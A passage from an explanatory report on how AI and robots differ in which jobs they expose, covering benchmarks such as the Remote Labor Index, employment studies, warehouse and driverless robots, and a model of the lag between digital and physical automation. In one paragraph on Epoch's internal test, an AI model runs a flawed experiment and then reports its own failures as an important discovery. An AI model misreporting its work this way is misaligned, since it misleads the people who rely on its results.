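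The measures are less consistent about some of the jobs near the top. Felten's index ranks legal work second of the 22 families, but the workers' judgements put it tenth. A first screen found that language models could save time on 85% of legal tasks, yet workers accepted only 49.8% of the output they saw, the lowest rate of any family. Plumbers, by contrast, are near the bottom of several AI rankings (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*). In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced four broad categories of AI exposure, from low to very high, alongside a dataset comparing five outside measures. These measures are probably too imprecise to support much finer categories.

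### What robots have already demonstrated

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, scores whether existing robots can perform each physical task in O\*NET. It defines a robot as an autonomous machine that senses and acts. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that definition covers automated car washes and warehouse arms but not surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout.

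Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, and today's robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all working time. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that the study behind these figures distinguishes three kinds of setting: places designed for robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly workplaces, such as warehouses; and unpredictable surroundings, such as roads. The 74% includes tasks that robots can do only in the first kind, so it is a poor guide to what they could do on an ordinary building site.

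Cost lowers the figure much further. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling at the past rate of about 3% a year, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. An immediate price cut of 20% would make robots cheaper for only about 0.8% of working time. Robots with cameras can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

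The study supports the broad split between AI and robots. Together, they could do about 80% of work, measured by time. Robots account for 34 percentage points of that, so about 46 must be work that language models can do and robots can't. The remaining 20% is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack. Scoring robots only on physical tasks separates the two technologies by task, but it doesn't guarantee that they affect different jobs, because most jobs mix physical and digital tasks.

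The two robot indices differ on repair work. Sartor and colleagues rank installation and repair among the five most exposed job families, while Legate-Yang and Massenkoff of Anthropic find that robots can do little general repair work today, even in highly controlled surroundings. Both could be right, because Sartor and colleagues measure which jobs robots would affect if they became able to handle many tasks in many places, and Legate-Yang and Massenkoff measure what robots have already shown they can do. If so, robots would affect repair workers, but probably later than drivers and warehouse workers, who rank high on both indices.

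Since 1977, jobs more exposed to robots have had larger falls in wages and employment. This suggests that exposure to robots does eventually matter, though the comparison alone can't show that robots were the cause. Each year, robots have also become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. They still can't do 26% of physical work, so at that rate they would now gain about half a percentage point of all physical work a year.

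### Jobs that are middling or low on both

Care work scores near average for both AI and robots, so it doesn't fit either side of the split. In the comparison of 22 job families, healthcare practitioners score slightly above average for both, while healthcare support and personal care score at or just below average. No family is far below average for both, but standardised scores can't show whether any job is safe, because they only compare jobs with one another.

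A middling score can also be the average of very different tasks. A nurse's record-keeping, for example, is highly exposed to AI, but much of her other work may not be. Anthropic's task-based study is more informative here, and finds that today's robots can do little of a nurse's work. Much of nursing therefore probably falls within the 20% of working time spent on tasks that neither technology can yet do.

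The numbers for care are also less reliable than those for most other families. The comparison includes only 2.1 million healthcare support workers and 0.2 million computer and mathematical workers, far fewer than the United States employs. This is presumably because the two indices use different versions of the official occupation codes, so 92 occupations dropped out. The missing jobs probably include many home care aides. Nordqvist reports that US projections still show demand for these aides growing through 2035.

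### Pay, education and sex

AI and robots also differ in the pay and education of the workers they affect. Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations by pay into 20 equal groups and found that average robot exposure falls from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest. The drop is larger across education levels, from 0.85 in the group that requires the least schooling to −1.22 in the group that requires the most. AI exposure, as measured by Felten's index, rises with both pay and education.

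The link with pay (rank correlation −0.42) is weaker than the link with education (−0.71). Some physical jobs pay well, and some badly paid jobs, such as caring for people, aren't especially exposed to robots. Pay therefore doesn't neatly separate the jobs exposed to AI from those exposed to robots. Office and administrative support, the largest job family in the sample, is well above average for AI exposure, but many of its workers earn modest wages.

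Robot exposure is highest in occupations with few women, falling from 1.11 in the group with the smallest share of women to −0.48 in the group with the largest. The pattern seems to be reversed for AI. According to thetimes.gr (2026), an Anthropic study based partly on actual use of Claude found that the jobs most exposed to AI have a larger share of women, and that their workers tend to be older, better paid and better educated.

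How strongly AI exposure rises with pay depends on how researchers measure it. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their index to fit the use of Claude, exposure shifted towards better-paid work, especially in law, finance and analysis. That may only be because people in those jobs use Claude more. The usage data also depends on Eloundou's older index, because Anthropic counts a task as used only if it was already marked as exposed in that index. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 would count as zero even if people had since found a way to use AI for it.

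### Regions and households

AI and robots also affect different places. Sartor and colleagues averaged workers' exposure scores within each industry, then looked at where those industries employ people. Logging, trucking and coal mining are the industries most exposed to robots, and legal services is the least exposed. About 18% of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43% in industries with high AI exposure.

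An industry counts as highly exposed to a technology if it scores at least half a standard deviation above the average industry. The shares therefore depend heavily on whether a few large employers fall above or below that cutoff. Schools and hospitals, for example, have low robot scores. So the shares don't mean that AI will affect more than twice as many people as robots will. Anthropic's figure of 34% of working time is a better guide to how much work today's robots could do, though it is based on tasks, while Sartor and colleagues' 18% counts workers.

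In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI and 62% are in industries with low exposure to robots. Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area have similar patterns. The share of workers in industries highly exposed to robots is 12% in New York State but 23% in Indiana and 24% in Kentucky. If digital work is automated first, large coastal cities will probably be affected before states that make and move goods. But job losses in an office district would also hurt its cafés, cleaners and taxi drivers, even if their work had not been automated.

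For some places, advanced robots would be a second wave of physical automation. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the more exposed ones. The most exposed zones had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for other reasons. Some of these places still depend on manufacturing and could lose jobs again when robots can do more of the work.

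Automation could disrupt a household once or twice, depending on which jobs its members do. A lorry driver married to an office administrator could see AI threaten one income and, years later, robots threaten the other. They would have a second wage to live on each time, but would go through two disruptions. Two married lawyers could both lose work at once. Differences between men's and women's jobs make the first kind of couple more common, while people's tendency to marry someone with similar schooling does the same for the second. None of these indices measures couples, so it's unclear which effect is stronger.

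The same person could also lose a job to automation twice. An office worker who loses her job to software and retrains as a delivery driver moves into one of the jobs most exposed to robots. A job in repair work or nursing would probably last longer, because today's robots can do little of either, but both take more training.

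## How far has automation got in each kind of work?

Exposure scores show which jobs a technology might affect, but not whether it can finish the work. To measure that, researchers now test AI systems on projects that somebody once paid for. By November 2026 the best system could complete about 40% of one set of freelance projects as well as a professional, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Robots work for paying customers without a human operator in only a few settings, such as mapped city streets and purpose-built warehouses.

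### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of automation in digital work is the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After screening these samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240.

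Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. For one project, the professional made a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and for another, a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

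An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps by itself, receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

Three judges assess each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives their rate of agreement as 94.4%. This is limited evidence that the judging is reliable, because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time.

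| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some early reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1% instead. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 attributes the discrepancy in *AI打工大排行* (2026) to US export controls, which had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The two figures are consistent if Fable 5 succeeded on 35 of those 218 projects and on three of the remaining 22.

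*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figure of 41.3% from Anthropic's published comparisons, in which two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. With only 240 projects, the 41.3% could be off by about six points in either direction by chance, but that is small next to the rise. The best score has doubled roughly every three months since the index began. That pace can't last much longer, because one more doubling would take the score to 83%.

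Better test conditions explain some of the improvement. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives their time limit as one hour. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. A business could make the same arrangements, so the later scores are a fairer measure of what AI can do. But the rise in scores exaggerates how much the models themselves improved between October and July.

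### What the scores mean for a client

An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean clients would cut their costs by 41.3%. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and the client first spends $150 on an AI agent. If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client still has to hire the freelancer the other 58.7% of the time. The expected cost is $150 + (0.587 × $200), or about $267, which is more than the cost of hiring the freelancer alone.

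For a project at the average price of $632.60, trying the agent first would cost about $521 and save money. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, it would have cost about $683 and lost money. Both figures use July's budget limit for Fable 5, so the real cost of an attempt may well be lower. Prices are also falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than for the previous version.

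The calculation also assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed on an expensive project as on a cheap one. In July, the Center for AI Safety found some support for this assumption, as success rates didn't fall for projects that took professionals longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

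The client must also work out whether the agent has succeeded, which takes time and sometimes expertise. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the model itself was crude and malformed. A client would have had to open it to find out.

Using another AI system to check the work would be cheaper, but so far it is unreliable. The index's developers built an automated judge and set its pass mark so that its overall results for older models matched those of human judges. It was too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but a client who relied on it would have accepted many projects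 that human judges rejected.

### What the projects leave out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and those whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, which produces the parts of software that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily inspect the work in a web browser. The remaining projects include a great deal of design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

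That selection probably makes AI look weaker than it is at ordinary office work, because models have generally been better with text than with images and sound. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was about 4%, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which experts rated the model's work at least as good as a professional's, a standard similar to the index's. The tasks took people about seven hours on average.

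APEX-Agents, a test from the hiring company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its top score was 30% in February. By September it had reached 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, though some of the rise may come from changes Mercor made to the test in between. AI has also become better at using ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

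Brand and Burnham, who work with Epoch AI, argue that even very high scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI can take over whole jobs. In the index and GDPval, the model receives everything it needs at the start. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files to make the search harder, but in all three tests the model gets one set of instructions and produces one set of results. An employee would ask what the client really wants, learn that the finance director dislikes pie charts, and revise the work after a meeting. Brand and Burnham therefore expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

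Their argument is more convincing for employees than for freelancers. A freelancer often does get a brief, a few files and a deadline, so an AI system that scores high on the index comes fairly close to replacing what the client buys. But many digital workers in the United States are employees, and much of what they know about their employer isn't in any file.

### A test inside a real organisation

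Epoch AI tried to include some of this missing context by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The researchers marked each result against the requirements they would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to a model.

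In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and their work on every task would have needed revision or been thrown away. The models tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they suggested promising research topics but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about those models.

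Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capability. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

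The selection of tasks biases the test against AI. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once models master them, a score of zero completed tasks is weak evidence of how much of the original workload AI has taken over. Epoch is also a small research group, whose work probably requires more judgement than processing invoices.

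Still, the test helps explain why capable AI can have modest economic effects. A model that meets 82% of the requirements may save an employee hours, but the employer still needs someone who can find and fix the other 18%. If later models meet all the requirements, that need could disappear quite suddenly, one task at a time.

### How much of this work people give to AI

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic developed a score called observed exposure, which measures how much people use AI for an occupation's tasks instead of how much AI could do. They start with the O\*NET tasks that Eloundou's index rates as possible for a language model to speed up. A task counts as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work. A covered task gets full weight if Claude performs it outright and half weight if Claude mainly helps a person. An occupation's score is the average across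 its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

Observed exposure in computer and mathematical jobs is 33%, compared with the 94% rated as feasible on Eloundou's index. Computer programmers score highest of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers score 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero.

In these numbers, a task counts as covered for everyone in an occupation once enough people use Claude for it, even those who have never tried it. So the numbers don't mean that AI does a third of all computing work. But the score includes only Claude, and it misses programmers who use rival models. Usage has also probably grown since Massenkoff and McCrory collected their data, because models have improved so much.

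Some of the gap between 33% and 94% comes from legal and practical obstacles. For instance, Eloundou's index counts authorising repeat prescriptions as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up. But they found no sign of people using Claude for it. A surgery would need software that connects to the pharmacy, and someone legally responsible for the prescription.

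Surveys of businesses suggest that many use AI, but often in limited ways. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports an international survey of executives in which 78% said their firms used AI. A World Bank survey gives 42.7% for firms in the United States and 23.4% for registered firms in India. The surveys cover different firms and probably use different definitions of AI use. A company where two people draft emails with a chatbot can count as an adopter, as can one that has automated its call centre.

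The executives estimated that AI had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the previous three years, and they expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The American respondents expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, which is small compared with most salaries. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest US technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

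### Employment and hiring

If AI were already replacing large numbers of digital workers, unemployment should have risen faster in the jobs where people use it most. Massenkoff and McCrory checked this in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with the 30% of workers with no observed exposure, and looked at whether the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

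The unemployment gap between exposed workers and the comparison group hardly changed. Unemployment among exposed workers rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession that doubled these workers' unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. It could easily miss a slower loss of jobs, and it can't detect harm that affects both groups equally.

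Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to new graduates. Someone who can't find a first job may stay at university or take bar work, and never appear in the figures as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, this group has started jobs in highly exposed occupations at an average rate 14% below the 2022 level, relative to the trend in unexposed jobs. The result is barely statistically significant, and there is no such fall among older workers.

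Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a similar pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, and they attribute most of this to slower hiring, not dismissals. Payroll records are less prone to the reporting errors that affect surveys, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than the Anthropic result alone.

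But something other than AI could explain both results. The most exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and the unexposed ones are largely physical or in-person, so anything that hurts office hiring will look like an effect of AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Employers that cut back often stop hiring junior staff first, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss an experienced employee. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to studying.

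Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October 2026 analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear link between AI use and employment. The executives in the international survey also reported almost no net effect on employment over three years, though more than 40% of their firms expected future gains or losses. The net effect could be near zero even if many people lost jobs, as long as a similar number gained them.

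Freelancers should feel the effects of AI early, because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests that AI creates some freelance work, even on the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index's projects. But budgets for AI-related projects don't measure how much simple work clients stopped advertising because a chatbot now does it. Both companies also have a commercial interest in a positive finding.

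Adverts for remote jobs are an even less direct sign of automation, since they also reflect each firm's policy, as Hansen and colleagues found. A fall in remote adverts could mean that software has replaced workers, or just that managers want staff back in the office.

The evidence suggests that AI may have slowed hiring of young people for some digital jobs in the United States, but hasn't yet caused widespread unemployment. Most of the data predates the jump in the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% to 41.3%, and employers would need time to respond to it.

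### Driverless vehicles and warehouse robots

A video of a robot doing housework can be misleading, because a person may be steering the robot from another room, or the video may show the only good attempt out of 20. Paid work that a robot does without a person controlling it is much stronger evidence of automation, because the company running the robot has to complete the job repeatedly and pay for any failures.

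Driverless taxis met that standard some time ago. By April 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities, with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo's staff can send a car guidance remotely when it requests help with a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, but the car drives itself. The service still needs people, but far fewer than one per vehicle.

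Uber handled about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, including deliveries, or more than 200 million a week. Waymo's weekly rides in April 2025 were roughly 0.1% of that, though it has probably expanded since. Its cars worked only in areas the company had mapped and tested, so their success there doesn't show that they could replace a driver on an unfamiliar mountain road.

Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. Aurora, an American company, began commercial deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, although it said the observer wouldn't drive. A company that pays someone to sit in the cab saves little on wages, even if software does all the driving. Lorry drivers also do work that self-driving systems don't, such as securing loads and dealing with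 customers at the warehouse.

Warehouses have far more robots. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 sites. Most of them move shelves, carts or packages around buildings that Amazon designed for them. Picking one item out of a crowded bin is harder. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the types of item the company stocks, and passed the others to a person. Amazon still employed about 1.5 million people.

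### Humanoids and household robots

Humanoid robots do little of the physical work that has been automated, though they get much of the publicity. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Shipments are also a weak measure of automation, because many humanoids go to laboratories, exhibitions and companies that want to try one out.

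Some humanoid robots work for paying customers. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit had been working there commercially for nearly a year and a half, so it averaged about 200 crates a day, which one person could probably move in a morning.

Homes are much harder to automate than warehouses, because no two are alike and few people would rebuild a kitchen to suit a robot. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores Neo couldn't do, the company planned to have an employee control it remotely, with the owner's permission. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot before its launch, a person controlled it for every task she saw.

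Remote control lets a worker operate a robot from somewhere else, perhaps another country, but it doesn't automate her work. It could let people do some physical jobs from home. Recordings of their work may then help engineers train robots to act alone, and those robots might eventually replace the operators.

More general robot software has made progress in unfamiliar homes. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The company found that the robot did better in unfamiliar homes when it had been trained in more homes, and that after about 100 training locations it performed almost as well as a robot trained in the test home itself. But these were research trials of a few kinds of chore, and a household robot would have to do such work every day without breaking things.

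General-purpose AI models are also getting better at controlling robots. According to Hinchcliffe, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% in RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test in which a model controls two robot arms. A simulation leaves out worn motors, slippery objects and cables that catch on things, but the result shows that a model people mainly use at a computer can now do a fair amount of physical planning and control.

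### Comparing the two on the same terms

Digital and physical automation look close in demonstrated ability. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that AI has shown it can do tasks that take up 40.2% of US labour time, and Legate-Yang and Massenkoff put the share for robots at 34%. Neither figure measures how much work machines have taken over.

We can compare kinds of work more strictly by checking whether a machine finishes a job to a standard a customer would accept, how often it does so without a person's help, and where it does so.

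| Work | What machines had achieved | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance design, media and analysis | 41.3% of test projects at a professional standard (November 2026) | Someone must find and redo the failures |
| Research office work | 82% of requirements, but no complete task (November 2026) | Context and judgement |
| City taxi driving | More than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week (April 2025) | Mapped areas in a few cities |
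| Long-distance haulage | Commercial driverless deliveries (spring 2025) | Few routes, and an observer back in the cab |
| Moving goods in warehouses | A million robots at one company (mid-2025) | Buildings designed for robots |
| Picking varied items | About 75% of item types for one robot (2025) | People handle the rest |
| Housework | Research trials and remote-controlled chores (2025) | No two homes are alike |

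The figures for physical work are older, which probably makes robots look further behind than they are. Even so, taxi driving is ahead of research office work by this standard. A driverless taxi completes the whole job, while Epoch's researchers still have to correct the work of the best AI model. Driving is physical work, but the task is narrow, the rules are written down, and one company can improve every car in its fleet at once. Moving standard crates around a purpose-built warehouse has similar advantages.

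Automation spreads more easily in digital work than in physical work. The same model can draft a contract and debug a website, and a firm on another continent can start using it within a day. A driverless taxi company has to buy another car for each extra ride at busy times, and usually has to test the service again in each new city. Robots also still cost more than people for nearly all tasks, which widens the gap.

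Office workers gradually hand over more of their tasks to AI, while a taxi driver may see no change for years and then lose most of her customers when driverless cars arrive in her city. An AI model that fails on more than half of its projects can still be useful, because a person can throw away the bad results. It spreads first as an assistant rather than a replacement. A driverless car that failed on even one trip in a hundred would be too dangerous to use without a driver.

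At the end of 2026, neither digital nor physical automation has passed the halfway mark that would start or end the interval, at least in the United States. The best AI system can complete almost half of the freelance projects in one test, but employers use AI for much less than it can do, and usually with a person involved. If the interval does begin, some drivers and warehouse workers will probably have lost their jobs before many accountants and managers do.

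## How long could the interval last?

Estimates of the interval's length run from a few years to more than 80. Forecasters disagree about when robots will be good enough to replace manual workers, how fast factories could then build the robots, and where employers would save money by buying them.

### Why physical work lags

Physical work lags partly because perception and movement are harder for computers than intelligence tests are, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988 and is known as Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, illustrates it with a robot that can beat chess grandmasters, where physically making the moves is harder than choosing them.

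Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to improve sight, balance and grasping than formal reasoning, so engineers have more to catch up with in the older skills. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is to automate, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil suggests that, to be hard to automate, a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, but it gains at once from seeing a predator sooner.

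People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest. Old, well-practised skills such as walking look easier than chess because almost everyone has them to a similar degree. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over much of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. That order has mostly held so far, though driverless taxis are an exception. AI as Normal Technology objects that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox, and doubts the evolutionary explanation. Even if the explanation is right, it only ranks skills by difficulty and doesn't predict how many years will pass between automating one and automating the next.

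Training data is a more practical obstacle. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody had kept a comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, points out that offices routinely produce documents and meeting notes, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

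Physical mistakes also do more harm. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail and try again with almost nothing lost, but a robot that drops a patient can't undo the damage. So robots have to be very reliable before anyone will leave them unsupervised, and they learn slowly by trial and error because each attempt takes time and may break something.

Software is also easy to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI model can run millions of copies, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar also think robot technology is improving more slowly. They estimate its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

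### Which obstacles are weakening

Simulation eases the shortage of data and makes mistakes less damaging. In the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026), Daniel Kuepper of the consulting firm BCG says robots can now do extensive training in virtual environments and transfer what they learn to real ones. He also cites models that combine vision, language and action, which let robots interpret complex commands, and a thousandfold increase in computing power over eight years.

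Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that these models' success rates still fall by 20% to 50% in surroundings that differ substantially from those in their training data. Robots already working for customers should help, because every shift produces more data, but customers won't use robots until they are useful.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this feedback between work and data in *Data-Driven Automation*. In one version of the model, a core of data-rich sectors such as software is automated first. Because the core's data mostly improves the core itself, the core attracts more computing power and other capital, and automation in the rest of the economy is delayed. This could describe automation advancing faster in digital work than in physical work, although the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

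However, their formula implies that a more productive core delays automation of the rest only if the core's output can easily replace what the rest produces. If an economy needs software and building work together, a more productive core makes capital cheaper relative to labour, so the rest is automated sooner. Software is a poor substitute for building work, so the feedback from data may shorten the interval.

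The model also predicts that, with a fixed amount of capital, automation slows near the end. The human share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to *t*<sup>−η/(1−η)</sup>, where *t* is time and η measures how much extra data improves a machine's productivity. At η = 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, the total time elapsed since the start must grow 16-fold for the human share to halve. But in one simulation the slowdown comes only after machines have taken over about 95% of tasks, long past the halfway point that ends the interval. In a version of the model where capital can grow, machines take over all tasks in a finite time.

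Better software doesn't remove the need to build each robot, so manufacturing could become the main obstacle once the others have weakened.

### Bara's model of the gap

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates the length of the interval in years. It starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can do any human task given enough computing power. In Bara's version, physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones.

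Let α be the number of operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that a computer needs to replace one hour of human work. If people do *L* hours of a task each year, replacing them takes α*L* operations a year. Total computing power starts at *Q*<sub>0</sub> operations a year and grows at a rate *g*:

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gt*</sup>

Machines can do the whole task once *Q*(*t*) reaches α*L*. Solving for the date gives

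*t* = ln(α*L* ÷ *Q*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *g*

Write α<sub>c</sub> for the cost of an hour of cognitive work and α<sub>p</sub> for an hour of physical work. Subtracting the cognitive date from the physical one gives

gap = ln(α<sub>p</sub> ÷ α<sub>c</sub>) ÷ *g*

Mistakes in the estimates of starting computing power or the amount of labour would move both dates equally and leave the interval between them unchanged.

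Bara sets α<sub>c</sub> at 10<sup>14</sup>, α<sub>p</sub> at 10<sup>21</sup> and *g* at 0.2, which is growth of about 22% a year. With a billion hours of work and 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year to begin with, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.1. The gap is ln(10<sup>7</sup>) ÷ 0.2, or about 81 years. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Physical cost ÷ cognitive cost | Gap if computing power grows 22% a year | Gap if it triples every year |
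|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 81 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 35 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 2 years |

Growth of 22% a year looks much too slow. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about 2.8 each year, even without more spending. The column for yearly tripling is therefore closer to recent experience, though the trends could slow.

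The cost ratio of ten million is also doubtful. Bara's introduction gives 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> operations for language models and 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for robots, so the ratio could be anywhere from 100 to ten million, and the example uses the top of that range. Bara cites Erdil's essay for the robot figure, but the essay contains no such estimate. Erdil puts the whole human brain, which controls the hands as well as doing mathematics, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, similar to one H100, a chip used for AI.

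Many robot-control models run on a single computer, often inside the robot. Bara's 10<sup>21</sup> operations per hour of work is nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> a second, which would probably occupy hundreds of H100s for each worker replaced. Today's robots can't do everything a manual worker can, and more capable models may need more computing power. Still, a ratio of a thousand seems easier to defend than ten million, and with yearly tripling it gives a gap of about six years.

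The starting figure is also inconsistent. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10<sup>22</sup> per year. Correcting this would move both dates about 86 years earlier, so physical automation would arrive in about 2031 and computers would have had enough power for the cognitive work by about 1950. The 1950 date is clearly wrong, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

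The formula is most useful for showing how strongly the gap depends on growth in computing power. It omits training data, reliability and the time it takes to build robots, so a calculated gap of six years wouldn't mean that machines will do most physical work six years after they do most digital work.

### The case for a short interval

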